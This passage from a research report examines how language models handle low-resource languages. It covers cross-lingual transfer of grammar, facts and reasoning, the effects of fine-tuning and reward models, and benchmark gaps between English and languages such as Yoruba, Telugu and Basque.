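| Dutch | 66.6 | 86.6 | 81.5 | 95.8 |
| Czech | 74.5 | 92.4 | 84.2 | 97.2 |
| Belarusian | 89.5 | 97.1 | 89.5 | 98.2 |
| Finnish | 95.2 | 98.8 | 84.2 | 95.0 |

The best large models now usually outperform Goldfish, but a model with about 100 times as many parameters can still do worse. In Finnish, the Goldfish model trained on 1 gigabyte of text beat all 12 multilingual models tested. None of the 33 languages is truly short of text, because the test requires a large collection of sentences with annotated grammar.

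Large models still have weak grammar in the scarcest languages. Chen and Jumelet tested the grammar of the largest model from each of six families before fine-tuning. The models scored between 62% and 69% in the study's 36 languages with the least web text, compared with 97% to 99% in the seven with the most. Some of the 36 are ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite, which may pull the average down.

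Text in other languages can't teach a model everything about a language's grammar, because the rules differ. In Polish, for example, the verb in "nobody came" also takes a negative, so the sentence is literally "nobody not came". A model has to see enough Polish to learn this.

### Facts

It is hard to tell whether a model learned a fact from English text or from text in another language. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They wrote many documents about each fact and added them to the training text of new models. Half of that text was English, and the other half was Arabic or Russian. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and the set of facts covered every combination.

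They then asked multiple-choice questions about the facts and fitted a straight line:

accuracy in language A = α + β_A × (times seen in A) + β_B × (times seen in B)

The ratio β_B ÷ β_A measures how much seeing a fact in language B helps compared with seeing it in A. The table gives the ratio as a percentage, averaged over both directions.

| Training text | Parameters | Value of a foreign exposure (%) |
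|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9 |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6 |
| English and Arabic in Latin letters | 360 million | −0.3 |
| English and Arabic, each Arabic word replaced by an English one | 360 million | 12.6 |
| English and Russian, each Russian word replaced by an English one | 360 million | 23.3 |

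In the smaller English–Arabic model, roughly 110 exposures to a fact in one language helped as much in the other language as one exposure there. The same model predicted English slightly better than a model trained only on the English half of the text. Arabic therefore helped a little with fluency and hardly at all with facts. The negative values come from measurement noise and mean that nothing transferred.

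The test with two copies of English shows that different tokens are enough to block transfer. The copies had identical words and grammar, but the model processed them as unrelated tokens and did not transfer facts between them. Replacing each Arabic word with an English one, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised the value of a foreign exposure 14-fold. Writing Arabic in Latin letters did not help, because the resulting tokens did not mean the same as the English ones.

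These models are small, and the value rose with model size for English and Arabic, so the largest current models may transfer more. A straight line is only a rough fit because models learn less from each further exposure. Invented facts are also simpler than much real knowledge.

A second experiment used real facts. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, continued training an English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, each with four plausible wrong answers. Then they removed every Persian sentence that named the subject of one of these facts and repeated the training. Any correct Persian answer now had to come from English, guessing or other clues.

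Persian accuracy was 46.6% with the full training text and 32.4% after the text containing the facts was removed. The English model scored 26.0% before training on any Persian. Removing a similar amount of text at random made no difference, so the drop came from losing the facts. Some knowledge transferred from English, but most of the gain came from Persian text containing the facts.

Facts about the Persian-speaking world transferred worst. Of the facts the model got right in English, it also got 41.5% of the general ones right in Persian, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. The median subject of a general fact appeared about 196,000 times in the English text, while the median subject of a Persian-related fact appeared 284 times. If an English mention counts for 1% as much as a Persian one, those figures equal about 2,000 and 3 Persian mentions. This is a rough guide, because a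 page can name a person without stating the fact. English text can therefore fill in famous facts for Persian speakers but not much about their own history and culture. Idioms probably have the same problem, though neither experiment tested them.

Much larger models also have trouble moving facts between scripts. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) gave five reasoning models questions about local knowledge from around the world, such as one in English about a Serbian monastery. After adjusting for each model's general ability and how well it read the language of the question, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when that language shared a script with the language the knowledge came from. Sharing a language family made no significant difference.

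Part of the problem is recognising names. When Bandarkar and colleagues gave three of the models the key name in its original script, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others. Sharing a script probably helps because names and related words then share tokens. This would fit Gaber and colleagues' finding that Latin letters alone do not help.

### Reasoning

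In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) measured how far reasoning transfers between languages by training nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles with checkable answers. Each run used puzzles in only one of 11 languages and rewarded the model for correct answers, with a smaller reward for reasoning in English. They then tested every model in all the languages. The table shows the average rise in accuracy, in percentage points, on the kinds of puzzle used in training.

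| Test language | Rise after training in English | Rise after training in the test language | Share obtained from English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 | 87 |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 85 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 75 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 74 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 61 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 54 |

Even Swahili got more than half of the possible improvement without any Swahili puzzles. This is far more than the 1% or so for facts, although the two percentages measure different things. Swahili had the lowest share despite its Latin script, so script does not fully explain the differences between languages.

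Reasoning may transfer well because the model can do most of it in English. The models reasoned in English in about 90% of attempts, even when the question was in a language they had not trained on, so they needed that language mainly to understand the question. When the team rewarded reasoning in the language of the question instead, average accuracy was 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, depending on the model. The loss was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

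Other results also indicate that reasoning transfers better than knowledge, but they differ on how reliably it does so. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 experiment in which reasoning that needed no outside facts transferred almost perfectly, while factual recall did not. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports that transfer from English varied a lot between models and was least stable in lower-resource languages. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), adding English reasoning examples improved maths across 44 other languages but hardly affected open-ended writing.

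### A close language and a distant one

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on the same school maths problems in 15 languages and separated the effect of having little text from the effect of being unlike English. It estimates that a model that solves half the problems in one language would solve about 68% in a language with one standard deviation more web pages (on a logarithmic scale), and about 44% in a language whose grammar is one standard deviation further from English.

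Larger models narrowed the gap caused by scarcity but not the one caused by distance. Distant languages also tend to need more tokens per word, so the tokeniser may cause some of the distance effect.

Afrikaans shares a script and many words with Dutch and English, so a model can learn much of its vocabulary, most reasoning and many facts from those languages. A larger model should close part of the remaining gap. A model still needs Afrikaans text to learn the idioms and points of grammar that differ from Dutch, and local knowledge that nobody has written down in English or Dutch.

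Telugu, from southern India, has its own script and belongs to a different family from English. Training in English gave about 60% of the possible gain in Telugu reasoning. Famous facts should partly carry over, but a model has to learn Telugu grammar, idioms and most local knowledge from Telugu text. Training on some other languages may even make a model worse at Telugu, as it did for Urdu and Pashto in the ATLAS experiments. A larger model will probably help too, but is unlikely to remove the disadvantage of Telugu being so different from English.

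## Does fine-tuning close the gap or widen it?

Fine-tuning teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions, mostly with English examples, so speakers of other languages depend on how well the new skills transfer to their languages.

### Example answers and preferences

Fine-tuning usually combines instruction tuning and preference training. In instruction tuning, developers show the model many requests, each with a good answer, and the model learns to answer in the same way. Preference training uses comparisons between answers and commonly has three steps:

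1. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a separate program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that agrees with those choices.
3. The main model writes new answers, and training adjusts it towards the kinds that score highly.

Instead of using a separate reward model, developers can train the main model directly on the comparisons or ask a chatbot to judge the answers (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, *M-RewardBench*, 2024). For puzzles and maths problems, an ordinary program can check the answer.

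Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If a and b are the scores of answers A and B, then

chance that people prefer A to B = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Only the difference between the two scores affects the result. If a reward model added 2 to every score in Hindi, e^a and e^b would both grow by the same factor, which would cancel out. A reward model can therefore choose the better of two Hindi answers every time and still give Hindi answers much higher scores than equally good English ones.

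### Where the examples come from

Developers get fine-tuning examples from paid annotators, volunteers, users' conversations, translation and other models. For English, they can hire annotators through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners who worked on more than 70 low-resource languages. Respondents said fluent speakers were hard or impossible to find on these sites, so research teams rely on personal contacts and online communities. More than two-thirds of respondents had at least once not received proper credit, such as payment for labelling data. The survey doesn't show how many speakers would do the work for pay.

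Aya, published in 2024, is the best-known collection of fine-tuning examples by volunteers, who spent a year writing and editing them in their own languages. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives Aya 3,944 training examples in Chinese, 3,854 in Spanish and 423 in Russian. Russian makes up more than twice as much of Common Crawl as Chinese, but Aya had about a ninth as many Russian examples. The supply of volunteers can thus produce shortages that have little to do with the amount of text on the web.

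Translation is faster. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) describes an earlier collection, Okapi, for which ChatGPT translated 52,000 English examples into 26 languages. More recent projects have reached languages with less text. *InstructLR* (2025) provides 50,000 examples each in Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde, which people speak in West Africa. Six open models scored near zero in these languages before fine-tuning and improved a lot after it. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) combines existing bilingual texts with examples from Google Translate, but two native speakers rated only 50 of the translated sentences.

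A model can also supply the examples. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, found no large set of Basque examples, so they had Meta's Llama 3.1 write English ones and translated them with a version of Llama they had trained on Basque. Users are another source. The team asked Basque speakers to compare answers from different models and offered prizes for taking part. In 14 days, about 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons, though the team had to ban some who cheated to win prizes.

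### Adding other languages to English examples

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) ran 220 fine-tuning experiments to measure how much performance models lose when fine-tuned only on English examples. They tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, school maths and API calling (turning a request into a command for another program). Each language had the same examples in translation, 10,000 for maths and about 3,000 for API calling.

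The table shows the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the team added one other language to the English examples. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the model trained on two languages beat the English-only model.

| Language of the test | API calling | Maths | Comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 | 87.5 |
| Another non-English language | +3.4 | +1.6 | 74.4 |
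| English | +0.9 | +3.4 | 75.0 |

The added language gained more than English did, so the gap between them narrowed. Adding more languages, up to ten, generally kept helping Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, while results in English, Spanish and Japanese levelled off. The smallest model, however, got slightly worse at API calling after four or five languages.

Fine-tuning on several other languages can partly replace examples in the test language. In Spanish and Japanese, models fine-tuned on nine other languages always did at least as well as models fine-tuned on English and the test language. In the low-resource languages, they matched those models in only 62.5% of cases.

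Part of these gains may come from longer training, because every added language brought more examples. The team trained each model until its results stopped improving, which should limit this effect. They also started from models pre-trained on all these languages, so the results may not hold for a language like Zarma.

### Translated examples and native ones

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on Aya's native examples in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and separately on equal numbers of examples translated from English. The native examples usually gave better results on exams written in Chinese and on Russian questions written by native speakers, but the two kinds of data did about equally well on school maths and general-knowledge questions translated from English. A developer who uses only translated tests could therefore conclude that translated examples are good enough.

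Translated examples could do harm because they contain errors and unnatural phrasing, or because they are about the English-speaking world. Chen and colleagues separated these effects by translating native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back, which added translation errors but kept the local content. Models trained on these examples did better than models trained on translated English ones, so the missing local content probably did more harm than the errors. But all three languages have good translation software, and errors are likely to matter more in Wolof or Zarma.

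Fine-tuning on native or translated examples does not make up for a lack of native text in pre-training. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) compares models pre-trained on native Indonesian with models pre-trained on machine translations into Indonesian, after identical fine-tuning on translated data. The two groups scored similarly at judging sentiment, but the models pre-trained on native text scored 3 to 11 points higher at detecting toxic language, which depends more on local culture.

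Developers can get more out of translated data by mixing it with the original English or rewriting it. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that adding the original English examples to Hindi translations improved results even in Hindi. Gains from more Hindi examples levelled off at about 60,000, and discarding the worst half of the translations made little difference. *The Art of Asking* (2025) finds that rewriting translated requests to make them more natural, varied and difficult works much better than translation alone.

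### How reward models judge other languages

Reward models are less accurate outside English. Gureja and colleagues translated about 2,900 comparisons into 23 languages with Google Translate, removed bad translations, and tested 25 reward models and chatbots acting as judges. Each had to pick which of two answers people preferred, so guessing scores 50%. Chatbots scored on average 3% lower in the other languages than in English, and the other types of model scored more than 8% lower. The gap between languages can be much larger for a single model. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 was right on 79.8% of the Spanish comparisons but only 64.0% of the Hebrew ones, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in all 23 languages.

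*Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that none of these languages is low-resource, so the drop is probably larger in Yoruba or Amharic. A less accurate judge gives the main model worse guidance, but these experiments did not train a model with the judges' scores, so they don't show how much of the gap in finished models comes from that guidance.

Judges can also be too generous. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four chatbots and four reward models score the same answers in English and the languages of M-RewardBench. The chatbots' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French and Italian near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl (rank correlation −0.81). Bad translations are unlikely to explain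 the higher scores, because they should lower them. Judges tended to give higher scores to text that was harder for them to predict, but that accounted for only part of the difference.

The Bradley–Terry formula can't detect this kind of shift. Several judges picked the better answer more than 90% of the time in every language, yet the share of answers above a fixed score differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. If developers keep only the training examples that score above a single cut-off, they will let through more poor answers in Hindi than in English. A separate cut-off for each language would avoid this.

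### Reasoning in the user's language

Many recent models write out their reasoning in English whatever the language of the question, so users who can't read English can't check the steps.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, pushed models to reason in the language of the request by starting their reasoning with a sentence in that language. On competition maths in 11 languages, a model with 32 billion parameters then used the requested language 98% of the time, up from 46%, but its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On school maths, which is easier, its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

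The models in that experiment had little practice at reasoning in most of these languages. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training closes the gap. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 43,218 worked maths solutions, most of them translated from English, and then trained it further with rewards. The table gives average results on competition maths in Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

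| Version of the model | Correct answer (%) | Reasoned in the requested language (%) | Never finished (%) | Correct, finished and in the requested language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 39.8 | 4.7 | 28.6 |
| After worked solutions | 61.4 | 99.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Then rewards for correct answers only | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Then rewards for correct answers and the right language | 60.1 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 60.0 |

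Fine-tuning more than doubled the share of solutions that a user could read and rely on, but accuracy fell by about 15 points. The change of language does not seem to be the main cause of the drop, because fine-tuning the same model on English solutions alone also lowered its accuracy in English, from 86.2% to 74.5%. The researchers suspect that the new examples overwrote some of the model's earlier maths training.

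The third row shows why the reward matters. When only correct answers earned a reward, the model went back to reasoning in English.

Other experiments found that training reduces how much performance models lose by reasoning in the user's language. On moral questions in *MET* (2026), instructing a model to reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points, but also training it to do so produced a gain of 2.02 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a company's paper on Greek, reports that fine-tuned models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time and stayed within a few points of their original general ability. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a model that reasoned in Japanese was competitive with models that reasoned in English on most tests but did worse on several.

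Japanese and Greek have plenty of text compared with most languages, and Dobler and colleagues found a larger loss in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. One reason may be that models make better use of English text. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models usually answered more accurately when given Swahili or Telugu reasoning in English translation than when given the original.

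### Adapting a model to one language

For a scarce language, adapting an existing multilingual model is nearly always better than training a new one. Sainz and colleagues tried 17 ways of adapting the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to Basque. They varied the starting model, whether they added about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text, and whether the example answers were in English, Basque or both.

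Training on Basque text helped most, raising average accuracy by up to 12 points. Starting from Meta's fine-tuned model worked better than starting from its pre-trained one. Once the model had been trained on Basque text, the language of the fine-tuning examples made little difference to test scores. Average accuracy was 62.3% with English examples, 61.5% with Basque ones and 62.4% with both, compared with 50.8% for the original model.

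The team then adapted the version with 70 billion parameters, using Basque text and English examples. The table shows accuracy on tests in Basque.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Adapted version (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque language exams | 43.6 | 68.0 | 74.3 |
| Basque culture and local facts | 53.5 | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Facts about the wider world | 83.5 | 87.4 | 91.0 |
| School maths | 76.4 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
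| General-knowledge exam | 68.5 | 68.9 | 76.7 |

The gains were largest in language skills and local knowledge, which transfer poorly from English, and much smaller elsewhere.

Text and example answers seem to help in different ways. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further pre-training on Japanese clearly raised academic scores, while Japanese example answers alone hardly changed them. Text alone is not enough either. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025), a Basque-adapted model scored 2.98 for answer quality without examples in the prompt, 3.99 with them, and 4.57 after instruction tuning.

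Adaptation can also damage skills a model already has. The Basque models that started from Meta's fine-tuned version got worse in English and Spanish as they improved in Basque. The loss in Spanish matters in the Basque Country, where many people also use Spanish. Training on Basque text combined with English examples gave the largest gain in Basque and the smallest loss in the other two languages.

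Safety training also tends to carry over less well to low-resource languages, as Sainz and colleagues found when they compared Llama's answers in Basque and English.

### The gap before and after fine-tuning

To find out whether fine-tuning widens the gap, researchers need to test the same model before and after. Chen and Jumelet did this by repeating their grammar test on the fine-tuned versions of the same six models. The table groups the languages by how much web text they have. The last column shows how much of its score above chance (50%) each group lost after fine-tuning.

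| Tokens of web text | Languages | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Loss of score above guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 7 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 13 |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 18 |

Fine-tuning lowered grammar scores in every group. The gap between the top and bottom groups hardly changed, going from 32.5 points to 32.0. But the bottom group's models were already close to chance, and they lost a larger share of their above-chance accuracy. By error count, the top group declined more, with errors rising 2.6-fold compared with only 8% in the bottom group.

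Comparing individual sentence pairs avoids some of this ambiguity. Chen and Jumelet took pairs that a model had got right before fine-tuning and matched them by how strongly it had preferred the correct sentence. In every family, the odds of getting such a pair wrong after fine-tuning were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the bottom group than in the top one. Fine-tuning therefore seems to damage grammar more in languages with less text, even when the model was equally sure beforehand.

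Some of the loss may come from the way the team ran the test, with plain sentences for the pre-trained models but a chat format for the fine-tuned ones. Adding a short introduction in the language being tested, such as "This is a sentence in German", raised the fine-tuned models' average from 78.3% to 80.6% and helped languages with little text most. The size of the loss also varied a lot between model families, and the cause is unclear because the developers have not published their fine-tuning data.

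Fine-tuning is meant mainly to improve skills such as reasoning, and its effect on the gap in those skills depends on the training data. The table shows the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, for four ways of training in the puzzle experiments by Dobler and colleagues. Accuracy was measured on the kinds of puzzle used in training.

| Language of the training puzzles | Rise in English | Rise in Telugu | Rise in Swahili |
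|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Equal shares of 11 languages | 23.8 | 22.6 | 20.7 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 18.7 | 32.2 |

Training on English puzzles improved the models in all three languages but widened English's lead over Swahili by 8.6 points. Training on equal shares of 11 languages widened it by only 3.1 points, though English scores were 2.1 points lower. Training on Swahili puzzles narrowed the gap by 11.8 points. English-only fine-tuning therefore helps Swahili speakers, but it amplifies the effect of scarcity more than multilingual fine-tuning does.

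The gap also widened on kinds of puzzle the models had not trained on. After the models were trained in English, their accuracy on these puzzles rose by 9.1 points in English, 7.0 in Telugu and 5.9 in Swahili.

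## How large are the gaps in accuracy and robustness?

The size of the gap between languages depends on the test. On a multiple-choice exam, the strongest models of late 2026 score almost as well in Yoruba as in English. Even strong models lose much of the meaning when writing in languages such as Quechua or Guarani.

### How researchers compare languages

A parallel test uses the same questions in many languages. Global-MMLU has exam questions in 42 languages, and Belebele has reading comprehension questions in 122 language varieties. Because the questions match, a lower score in one language suggests that the model handles that language worse, but a poor translation or a grader that works less well in that language can also lower the score.

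Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, measured how much of a gap comes from the test itself. They machine-translated a test for AI agents into ten languages. These agents are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. Each of seven agents attempted every task three times. They solved between 8.8 and 18.4 percentage points fewer tasks in the ten languages than in English.

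The team traced 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faults in the translations and 10% to the grading program. If these shares hold for every agent, the agents account for only about 4.8 points of the smallest gap, which is 8.8 points.

Some failures are hard to assign to one cause. English uses articles and plural endings to show how many things a request covers, while Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often leave the number unstated. Some agents did more than the user wanted because the translated request lacked these cues. The team counts this as the agent's failure, but a native writer might have added a word to make the number clear.

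Parallel tests also keep the subject matter of the original. Global-MMLU is translated from an English exam, so it can't show whether a model knows much about Yoruba history. Such tests probably understate the gap, since local knowledge transfers poorly from English.

Native tests avoid these problems because people write the questions in each language, but the questions then differ between languages, so the scores are hard to compare. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) gives the example of INCLUDE, a collection of native exam questions that can test German on driving licence rules and French on other topics.

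The grammar part of M-GATE, the 30-language test by Burkert and colleagues, has the same limitation. Linguists wrote sentences in each language, half of them with an error that has no equivalent in English, such as a wrong ending on the Finnish word for Thailand. The test includes only the 100 sentences per language that the most models got wrong. The two best of 53 models classified about 68% of these correctly, and the median model did no better than guessing.

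Models did far better on errors that the team had not selected for difficulty. They also did better on the Nepali set than on the Khmer one, but this may only mean that the Khmer sentences were harder.

Judging by Massoud and Ahmadi's count, most languages have no test of either kind. Where a test exists, the score can be misleading if the model handles the language poorly. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) introduced the first test of social stereotypes in Konkani, the language of Goa in India. It has 313 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe, and an unbiased model should prefer the stereotypical sentence in about half the pairs.

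Five older multilingual models scored close to 50% in Konkani, although most of them clearly favored the stereotypes in English. A control test indicated that the Konkani scores looked fair only because the models handled the language too poorly to favor either sentence. One of the models was trained on fewer than 39,000 words of Goan Konkani.

### Do the tests match what users think?

Sainz and colleagues compared their Basque models' test scores with Basque speakers' rankings of the models. The rank correlation was above 0.80, and it was especially high for tests written in Basque rather than translated.

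Skorobogat and colleagues found no such match for INCLUDE. They compared three open models, each in one version that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The rank correlation with ratings on LMArena, a site where users choose between models' answers, was −0.26 for INCLUDE scores and −0.09 for scores on MT-AIME24, a translated competition maths exam.

The two results probably differ because the Basque models varied in how much Basque they had learned, which a Basque test can measure, while the three open models were about equally strong. Longer reasoning raised the open models' exam scores without making users like their answers more. The negative correlations are also very uncertain, since they come from only six model versions and seven languages, all with plenty of text.

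Skorobogat and colleagues went through all the errors of one version of Qwen3 by hand and sorted them by cause. On the maths exam in French, Russian and Thai, every error came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the question. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in knowledge. Once a model can read a language well enough, these exams mostly measure its maths and its knowledge of facts.

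### Exam scores from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each current Claude model's scores on the Global-MMLU exam in other languages as a percentage of its score in English. The table adds the 2025 models from that year's version of the page, and the 2024 models from the *Multilingual Support* page for Claude 3.5, with raw scores converted to the same unit. Spanish is a high-resource language, Hindi is in the middle, and Swahili and Yoruba are low-resource.

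| Model | Year | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 96.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (small) | 2024 | 94.6 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 2025 | 96.4 | 92.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 2026 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

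Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90.1% of the questions correctly in English and 58.5% in Yoruba, so it made about four times as many mistakes in Yoruba. If Claude Fable 5.2 gets 95% right in English, it makes about 1.3 times as many mistakes in Yoruba.

Low-resource languages gained the most points, but the gap with English shrank by about 95% in all four languages from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2. Yoruba rose faster than Spanish mainly because it started lower.

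Some of the improvement comes from changes in how Anthropic tested the models. The earlier figures use a professional translation of the English exam into 14 languages instead of Global-MMLU, and the 2024 models did not have the long reasoning mode that the later ones used. The newest scores also leave out questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. No score leaves out more than 1.7% of the questions, but the gap between English and Yoruba for Claude Fable 5.2 is only 1.5%.

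The English questions have also been public for years. A model that has memorised an English answer only has to recognise the question in Yoruba, so memorisation could raise its Yoruba score even if its Yoruba has not improved.

The gap is still large in smaller, cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, 6% lower in Swahili and 2% lower in Spanish. Even so, it does better in Yoruba than Anthropic's strongest model of mid-2025 did.

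Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, and 94.0% on Global-MMLU. Indian subject matter therefore doesn't seem to cause a large drop. But the card gives no scores for individual languages, and one could be well below the average. If ten of the languages scored 94% and the eleventh 83%, the average would still be 93%.

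In 2025, the models that Lundin and colleagues tested on AfriMMLU averaged 30 points lower in 16 African languages than in English. Most of them were weaker than current models, and Claude's Swahili and Yoruba scores suggest that the strongest models have since narrowed the gap a lot on exams of this kind. Some developers don't publish comparable figures. Caciolai and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking had no multilingual results.

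### Larger gaps when models have to write

A model only has to read a language to answer multiple-choice questions in it, because it can reason in English and then pick a letter. The gaps are larger on tests that require the model to write in the language.

One such test is round-trip translation. A model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the two English texts. The test doesn't require a reference translation or a judge who knows the other language.

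Skorobogat and colleagues made the task harder by sending each text through four languages in a row. Their benchmark, LiT, has 200 texts and eight of these chains. The African chain, for example, goes from English to Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic and back to English. An AI judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it scores at least 80. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed for the better version of each model.

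| Model | High-resource chains (%) | Medium-resource chains (%) | Low-resource chains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters (Google, open) | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters (Alibaba, open) | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5 (open) | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Kimi K2 (open) | 84.0 | 65.0 | 2.8 |

The five models differ by up to 13 points on the high-resource chains and by up to 56 points on the low-resource ones. A developer who tested only high-resource languages would see little reason to prefer Gemini 3 Flash to GLM-5, but a Hausa speaker might find only one of them usable.

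These figures overstate the gap for some languages, because one weak language can make a whole chain fail. Results also varied between the two low-resource chains. Gemini 3 Flash passed 78.5% of texts on the African chain but 40.0% on the South American one, which includes Quechua and Guarani as well as Portuguese and Spanish. Round trips can also miss errors. For example, if a model leaves an English word in its Swahili text, it can easily keep that word when translating back into English.

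M-GATE tests one language at a time, so its scores are easier to interpret. Burkert and colleagues had two AI models draft English sentences with meanings that translation often loses, such as idioms, hints and pronouns that could refer to two people. Experts reviewed and revised the drafts into a set of 100. The main score, on a scale from 0 to 1, uses the 50 sentences that were hardest for four strong models. Three AI judges rate how much of the meaning is preserved. On 300 samples, their ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of professional annotators.

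The average score across all models was 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. The next table shows how scores changed from the earliest models in the study to the newest, based on trend lines through the 53 models.

| Group of languages | Earliest models | Newest models | Share of the distance to a perfect score closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
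| High-resource | 0.82 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Low-resource | 0.33 | 0.51 | 27 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.49 | 0.34 | – |

In this study, low-resource languages improved faster even after accounting for their greater room for gains. The gap shrank by about 31%, much less than the 95% on Anthropic's exam scores. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's follows the strongest models of one company and the study's averages over many developers. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on low-resource languages. The study has few models from before 2025, so the starting points are uncertain.

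The agent test found gaps even in languages with plenty of text. Its ten languages include Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, in each of which Claude Opus 5.5 scores within 1% of its English exam score. On the agent tasks, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.1 points lower in the ten languages than in English. Caciolai and colleagues found that agents looked up more information and took fewer actions when working outside English. Larger models in the same family did not have smaller gaps.

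An agent may lose more accuracy than a model answering exam questions because it has to get a series of steps right, with translated names and messages matching at each one. That would fit the finding that the gap was concentrated in tool use and the final response rather than in calculation.

### How closely scores follow the amount of text

Across the 29 languages in M-GATE's translation test, the correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of the web text in Common Crawl was 0.86. That share thus accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores.

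Related languages often have similar amounts of text, which could exaggerate the correlation. Burkert and colleagues therefore calculated it separately for the ten Indo-European languages (0.86) and the other 19 (0.84).

On a rough line from German (5.98% of pages) to Fijian (0.0001%), the score falls by about 0.12 points for each tenfold drop in a language's share of pages. The table compares that line with the scores of three languages.

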